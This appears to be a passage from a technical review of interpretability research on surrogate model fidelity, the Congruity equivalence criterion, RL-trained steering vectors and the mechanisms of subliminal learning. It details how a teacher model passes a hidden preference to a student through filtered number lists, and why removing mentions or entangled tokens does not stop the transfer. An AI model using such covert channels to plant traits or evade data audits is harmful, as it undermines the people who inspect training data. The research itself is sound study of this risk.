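*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found with different but equally defensible methods were not functionally interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that one circuit can reproduce a model's behavior well while combining two distinct mechanisms. So there can be more or fewer circuits than mechanisms. Instead of counting circuits, it's better to test each one on the inputs used to find the others.

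### Models that agree on answers but not on reasons

Researchers sometimes use an open model to explain a closed one whose activations they can't inspect. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested when this is justified by comparing eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all older than the current leading models.

Their main test used yes/no questions about short passages. They recorded each model's log odds, then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured how much the log odds changed. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that can be predicted from the other's with a straight line. The median r² was 0.72 for the log odds but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. When they removed single words instead, the median was 0.17. Measurement noise can't account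 for the sentence result, because repeating the measurements gave an r² of at least 0.91.

Part of the gap comes from combining questions with different correct answers. Suppose two models' log odds average 3 when the correct answer is yes and −3 when it is no, with unrelated variation around those averages that has a standard deviation of 1. The overall r² is then 0.81, even though neither model's confidence predicts the other's among questions with the same answer.

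| Questions with the same correct answer | r² for log odds | r² for removed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer true, all questions | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer false, all questions | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer true, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer false, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

On questions that both models answered correctly, the models were more similar in which sentences mattered than in their confidence. This comparison selects questions by the models' answers, so it doesn't establish a general rule. But it shows that a high overall correlation can hide differences in both confidence and reasons.

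Internal similarity wasn't a reliable guide either. Attention patterns were similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's response to removed sentences. Chlenski and colleagues also compared how removing a sentence changed the final activations. Agreement across models was high for the size of the change (0.84) but low for its alignment with the direction that determines the log odds (0.20).

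The same test can compare two explanations of one model. Removing the words "after a week" from the dollars question should change the log odds a lot if the model's answer depends on the wait, and hardly at all if it depends on a preference for a particular letter. Two explanations that predict the same change could still describe different mechanisms, because removing text shows only which inputs matter.

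### A criterion for equivalence

Sun and Toneva propose a positive criterion. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all these networks, they estimate the answer from samples with an algorithm called Congruity:

1. Draw two variants of each model. A variant changes parts of the model that don't matter for the behavior, so it should keep the same interpretation.
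2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their internal vectors.
3. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly the best linear map turns one's vectors into the other's, using the worse of the two directions.
4. Check whether the first model's variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second model. Record 1 if so and 0 if not. Do the same starting from the second model.
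5. Repeat with new variants and calculate the share of 1s for each model, p₁ and p₂.

The score is

Congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two sets of variants are the same, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5 and the score is 1. If variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to variants of the other model, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and the score is 0.

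The formula is flawed because it also gives 1 when p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0. This could happen if the first model's variants form a tight cluster and the second model's variants lie far apart all around it. Each variant of the second model would then be closer to the cluster than to any other variant of its own model. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately is therefore safer.

The test on the six hand-coded permutation detectors is the best evidence for the method, because the algorithms are known. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each detector by training new networks until interventions on their internal variables had the same effects as in the original program. The variants had two to six layers and vectors of 32 to 2,048 entries, so a similar architecture can't explain the results. The average score of 0.43 among the sorting programs corresponds to variants of the same program being closer to each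 other than to variants of a different program about 79% of the time. The score of 0.01 between sorting and counting programs corresponds to more than 99%.

The John-and-Mary experiment used ten variants of each GPT-2 and Pythia model, made by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with their outputs on a prompt with the names swapped. The high scores within each family (0.73 and 0.92) are encouraging, because the models differ considerably in size. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, so differences between their circuits may not fully explain the score of 0.13 between them. A better test would compare models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same algorithm.

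### Applying the criterion to one model

Sun and Toneva's definition compares two interpretations of the same circuit, whereas congruity compares networks. In principle, the definition can therefore apply to an activation-level and an output-level explanation of one model. Each explanation's implementations are the networks it would be true of.

Suppose the activation-level explanation is that a direction at layer 13 represents impatience and raises the log odds of the impatient letter by 2. The output-level explanation is only that these log odds rise by 2. Any network that implements the activation-level explanation also implements the output-level one. But if we remove the direction and add 2 to the letter's log odds at the output, the resulting network implements only the output-level explanation, so the two explanations are compatible but not equivalent.

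Describing the model as a single step from input to output can make the two explanations look equivalent. Sun and Toneva prove that any two models with the same outputs have equivalent interpretations if the level of detail can be chosen freely. So both explanations must use the same level of detail, for example one variable per layer. The output-level explanation also needs an added claim about the model's internals, such as "a late layer adds a fixed amount to the letter's logit".

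The next step is to make two sets of variants, each of which should preserve one explanation, including its predictions about interventions, and change as much else as possible. The first set keeps the role of the layer-13 direction and changes the late layers, while the second keeps the late addition and changes layer 13. One then tests each set with the other explanation's interventions. If the late addition disappears in some variants where the layer-13 direction still works, the explanations are not equivalent. If every variant in both sets also fits the other explanation, that supports equivalence, but only for the kinds of changes tried.

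Running Congruity on two sets of variants of one model could give a misleading score. If researchers change only components that are irrelevant under both explanations, the two sets will be the same and the score will be close to 1, even if the explanations differ about other components. Researchers have to change the parts of the model where the explanations differ.

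## Two worked judgments: trained reasoning vectors and subliminal learning

Researchers have explained two behaviors using both vectors and tokens. One is the improvement in mathematics that a model gets from reinforcement learning. The other is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it.

### Steering vectors trained on math problems

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained their steering vectors by reinforcement learning instead of computing them from contrasting prompts. They started each vector at zero and left the model's own weights fixed. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 math problems, and a program checked them. Training made answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers were right, each right answer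 counted for 0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25.

They trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers). They also trained a version with vectors at all layers together. The table shows average percent accuracy on six math benchmarks. Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

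| Setup | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 |

With sampling, vectors at all layers recover nearly the whole gain from full fine-tuning. In Qwen, the last-layer vector alone recovers 51% of the gain with sampling and 66% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding by itself improves untrained Qwen by 10.5 points, so part of any gain under sampling could come from less random choices. In Llama, the last-layer vector adds 3 points with sampling but only 0.1 with greedy decoding, so it may do little more than reduce randomness.

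### At the last layer, the two explanations nearly coincide

Only normalization and the unembedding matrix follow the last layer, so a vector added there amounts to a list of logit changes. Sinii and colleagues read this list with the logit lens, leaving out normalization. In Qwen, the top token was "To", and its unembedding row had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with the vector. In Llama, the top tokens were "final" and "Step", but no token's cosine similarity exceeded 0.12.

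The model receives the same vector at every position, yet the probabilities changed most at the first token of the answer. This is expected because a rise in log odds barely changes the probability of a very unlikely token. For example, a rise of 3 would take "To" from 10% to 69% at the start of an answer, but only from 0.001% to 0.02% in the middle of a sentence.

If the vector works mainly by making answers start with "To", supplying that word should help about as much. Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt and ran the untrained Qwen model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both decoding methods, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Appending "Step" also helped Llama, and with greedy decoding it helped more than the vector did, perhaps because the vector also disturbs later tokens.

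Two output-level explanations can be compared with the vector. The full list of logit changes is a translation of the vector, as long as one computes the effect of normalization in each context. The other explanation, that the vector makes the model start with "To", is much shorter but leaves about a quarter of the gain unexplained. That quarter could come from other tokens or from later positions. One could test this by supplying "To" and adding the vector only from the next token onward.

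Neither explanation covers why answers that start with "To" are more often right. The model uses all of its layers to compute each later token, and those layers take the opening word as part of their input. The vector and the list of logit changes are the same explanation of the first token, but neither fully explains the better math.

### What remains unexplained at earlier layers

A vector added at the penultimate layer passes through one more layer. Sinii and colleagues tested which parts of that layer matter by adding the vector at different points. Adding it after the whole layer, so that it acted only on the output, had an effect comparable to that of the last-layer vector. The last-layer vector's gain is about two thirds of the penultimate vector's, so the penultimate vector's direct effect on the output probably accounts for much of its gain. Adding the penultimate vector after attention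 but before the MLP preserved over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.

In Qwen, the vector could have its full effect without changing the attention weights. Part of the effect was lost when the vector skipped attention, and adding it only to the values of one attention head restored that part. Attention weights sum to one, so adding the same amount to every value adds that amount to the head's output. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the values are 2 and 5, the output is 2.9. Adding 1 to both values gives 3.9, and the increase would be 1 whatever the weights were.

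Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at the point after attention, and these did about as well as the penultimate-layer vectors in both models. Attention is therefore unnecessary for the gain, although a newly trained vector may work differently from the original. Besides "To", the penultimate-layer vector in Qwen also favored line breaks, the markers that start comments in Python code, and words such as "calculations" over "solution".

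A fixed list of logit changes can't fully explain how vectors at still earlier layers work. Training the last-layer vector is a search for the best fixed addition before the output, and the resulting vector reaches 29.4% with sampling, while the layer-14 vector reaches 40.0%. Unless training missed a much better last-layer vector, the layer-14 vector must change the logits in ways that depend on the context.

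The activations support this. At the last layer, the shifts caused by the layer-14 vector have an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with their own mean, so roughly half of their squared length varies with the context. Their similarity to the last-layer vector is 0.15. The mean shifts caused by the vectors from all earlier layers are similar to each other (at least 0.75), but their similarity to the last-layer vector's shift is about 0.21. Training therefore seems to have produced one kind of solution at the last layer and another kind, or a few related kinds, at earlier layers.

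Different vectors don't always work equally well, either. At layers 14 and 15, vectors trained to be perpendicular to the original performed worse, and each additional one performed worse still. A low score at one layer can also result from where the vector is inserted. The vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen reached only about 21%, but Sinii and colleagues recovered most of the loss by inserting the vector just after the next normalization step.

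The table compares the vectors with output-level explanations by grade of sameness.

| Grade | Last layer | Earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Output match | Shown by algebra for the full list of logit changes; "To" alone explains about three quarters of Qwen's gain | Refuted for a fixed list of logit changes |
| 2. Intervention match | Shown by algebra for the full list; partly shown for "To" | Refuted for a fixed list |
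| 3. Shared variable | Not a separate question, because only the output step follows | Untested for a list that varies with context |
| 4. Same algorithm | Shown for the output step, but not for the rest of the answer | Untested; the route through the penultimate layer is partly known |

### How a preference passes through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling it that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything else. They train a "student", the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The student then tends to say "cat" when asked for its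 favorite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) replicated the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the share of "cat" answers rose from 2% to 68%. Training other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same lists changed the share by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. The student apparently has to start from the same model as the teacher. Even then, not every preference transfers, and some open models show little effect.

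The output-level explanations concern the tokens in the lists, while the activation-level one concerns a vector that the student learns.

### Token entanglement

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) explain a 2025 proposal by Zur and colleagues that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens. The vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has entries, so the unembedding rows can't all be independent, and raising one token's logit also raises some others.

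For example, suppose activations have two entries and the rows are (1, 0) for "owl" and (0.8, 0.6) for "087". The teacher's preference for owls shifts its activations by (1, 0). This raises its logit for "owl" by 1 and for "087" by 0.8, so "087" appears more often in its lists. Learning to write "087" then shifts the student's activations by (0.8, 0.6), which raises its logit for "owl" by 0.8.

This explanation makes three predictions that the others don't. The similarity of the rows should predict which numbers go with which animals, removing the entangled numbers from the lists should stop the transfer, and the student should acquire a bias toward a word rather than a broader trait.

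Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested the first prediction in Llama models without any training, by telling the model that it loved one of 1,110 numbers and then asking for its favorite animal. Across numbers, the similarity of the rows correlated only weakly with the animal's score, averaging 0.19 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The association may not exist in Qwen models, which split these numbers into several tokens. When Velmurugan scored all the digits in two small Qwen models, the correlation between the animal's effect on the number and the number's effect on the animal was about −0.05.

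The second prediction failed. Blank and colleagues report that when Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, the student still acquired the preference.

The third prediction also seems to be wrong. Blank and colleagues' students learned from lists of numbers to write haiku or talk like a pirate. Asked to "tell me about a river", one replied with a short poem, and it's hard to see which pair of tokens could cause that. A simple bias toward the word "cat" might make the cat-loving student name the cat as its least favorite animal too, but Blank and colleagues point out that it never does. This is weaker evidence, because "cat" could become a more likely answer to that question without becoming the most likely one. Steering too strongly with an animal's vector also made models name that animal as their least favorite. Measuring the change in log odds on both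 questions would be a fairer test.

### Where entanglement does carry a preference

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found a setting where entanglement matters a lot. A teacher model learned to prefer one word, such as "seven", and a student model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that one. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability for the excluded word still rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

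The tokens that rose with the hidden word had unembedding rows similar to its own, and for "seven" they were other number words. Excluding the 5, 20 or 100 most similar tokens from training reduced the word's final probability from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03, respectively. Excluding the same number of random, equally common tokens had no effect. Removing the overlap between the hidden word's row and its neighbors' rows brought the probability below 0.001, while removing the overlap with random directions did not change it.

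These results are strong, but they don't show that "087" carries a preference for owls. The neighbors of "seven" have related meanings, and the student saw the teacher's full probabilities, not just its text. The transfer also worked between separately trained models, which rarely happens in normal subliminal learning. Madl repeated the experiment with number lists, using a favorite digit as the preference. The digit's probability rose to only 0.017, and editing its row removed the effect, as before. Madl therefore doesn't claim entanglement is the main carrier in that setting.

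Madl calls the entanglement and steering-vector accounts "two views of one mechanism", because a single direction explains 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's logit rose. That figure is close to what the algebra of the last layer guarantees when the unembedding matrix is fixed. In this setting, the two accounts are consistent about the output step, but this doesn't establish which earlier computation produces the direction.

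### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues proposed another token-based explanation, which Morgulis and Hewitt also summarize. At most places in a list, teachers with different preferences would write the same next token. At a few places, called divergence tokens, several tokens are about equally plausible and the teacher's preference decides which one it writes. For instance, a cat-loving teacher might write 4 where an owl-loving teacher would write 6.

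This predicts that leaving these few tokens out of training will stop the transfer, whether or not they resemble any animal's token. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues found this. If teachers always write their most likely token, the result makes sense, because a token that every teacher would write contains no information about which teacher wrote it.

The divergence account locates the signal in the data, but it doesn't explain what the student learns from the divergence tokens. The student could learn a table of digits, a bias toward a word or a steering vector. The divergence account is therefore compatible with the vector account and with most others.

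### A steering vector passed from teacher to student

Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's instruction acts mostly like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar one. The teacher's vector is its mean activation on number prompts with the instruction minus its mean activation without it. The student's vector is its mean activation after training minus its mean activation before. The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily during training, but it stayed around 0.1 for a student trained on lists from an unbiased teacher.

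They then intervened on both vectors:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while the teacher writes the lists | Nearly all of the transfer disappears |
| Write the lists with the vector instead of the instruction | A student trained on them still acquires the preference |
| Add the student's vector to the untrained model | The model shows the preference |
| Restore the original activations along the student's vector | Over half of the preference disappears |

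Adding the teacher's vector to the untrained model also made the teacher's lists more probable, by about a third as much as the instruction did. A student that learns the vector therefore gets better at predicting the numbers in the data.

The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, how strongly a vector steered the untrained Qwen model correlated at 0.75 with the student's preference. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no steering effect, and those preferences didn't transfer. The peacock vector steered well, but the student needed ten passes through the data instead of two to learn the preference. Using Blank and colleagues' released results for 16 animals, Velmurugan found that the correlation was 0.77 for steering and 0.56 for the similarity of the unembedding rows. With so few animals, the difference is only suggestive.

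Further evidence comes from students of teachers steered with random vectors. These students learned the vectors too, even though random vectors have no meaning that could show up as a preference. On this account, a meaningful vector has model-specific side effects on the numbers. Removing every mention of cats leaves these side effects in the data, but a student with different internals can't use them to recover the vector.

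### How far the vector account holds

As with the earlier tests of steering vectors, we can ask how natural the steering was. For Qwen, Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector at three times its natural length, much closer to natural than the factors of 26 and 77 for function vectors. But they took the student's vector from layer 10 and added it at all 28 layers, at 0.6 times its length each time. If later layers cancel none of it, the total is about 17 times the original vector. Adding the vector produces the preference, but that doesn't establish that the student uses the same vector in the same way. The removal experiment is better evidence, though it leaves part of the preference unexplained.

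Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report a result that seems to contradict the account. When they steered the teacher with a vector, the student's activations shifted in the vector's direction, most strongly at the layer where they had added it. When they gave the teacher an instruction instead, the student acquired the preference without a matching shift at any layer.

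However, their vector came from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", not from the teacher's instruction. Thinking about cats and loving them may correspond to different directions, so the prompted student could have learned a vector that this comparison missed. They also tried and failed to train a single steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's lists, a result that is harder to dismiss. They used small Gemma and Llama models, whereas Blank and colleagues' main results are for Qwen.

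What the student learns also depends on the context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model to prefer wolves, with its default system prompt, which gives the model's name, in place during training. The model then named the wolf in 50% of answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 13% when tested without one. A constant vector would have worked in both cases.

Most of the preference returned when the changes from training were switched on only at the name "Qwen", and very little remained when they were switched on everywhere else. Copying MLP outputs from the first half of the trained model into an untrained one also recreated the preference at many positions, but not at the last token before the answer. Attention therefore has to carry the signal to the answer. This is further evidence against a simple bias at the output and suggests that the student learns to add something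 like a vector in a familiar context.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) proposes that the student in effect recovers the teacher's system prompt. It found that transfer became much stronger when the student had the same extended system prompt in training and testing. This finding fits the dependence on context, and the proposal doesn't conflict with the vector account, since a vector can approximate much of what a prompt does.

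The training method may partly explain why the change looks like one vector. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which restricts each change in the weights to a few directions. Nief and colleagues found that the strongest direction alone often recovered most of the effect, and that transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer when they trained all the weights, but they had steered their teachers with a vector. It is uncertain how well the vector account describes students trained without LoRA on the outputs of prompted teachers.

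### How the signal travels and what the student learns

The divergence-token account mainly describes how the signal reaches the student, and the vector account describes much of what the student learns, at least in Qwen with LoRA, so the two are compatible. The entanglement account covers both how the signal reaches the student and the bias the student learns. In the standard experiment with number lists, the evidence is against entanglement as the main explanation. In Madl's setting, entangled tokens do carry the preference, and the vector and the logit changes describe the same change at the output.

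The table compares each token account with the vector account.

| Grade | Entanglement, number lists | Entanglement, Madl's hidden word | Divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Output match | Refuted: students also learn styles such as haiku | Shown by algebra at the output | Untested: the account doesn't predict the student's answers |
| 2. Intervention match | Refuted: transfer survives without the entangled tokens | Partly shown: changing the tokens stops the transfer, but there is no matched change to the vector | Untested: each intervention stops the transfer, but nobody has matched them |
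| 3. Shared variable | Evidence against it: the copied signal doesn't work at the last token | Untested | Untested: the account names no internal variable |
| 4. Same algorithm | Refuted by the failed intervention match | Untested | Untested |

A matched experiment could test whether the divergence tokens and the vector are two stages of one process. If they are, adding the teacher's vector should make the lists more probable mainly at the divergence tokens, and leaving out more and more of those tokens during training should weaken the student's vector and its preference together. If the preference disappeared while the vector remained, the vector would not be what gives the student its preference. If only the vector disappeared, the student would have to be storing the preference in some other form.
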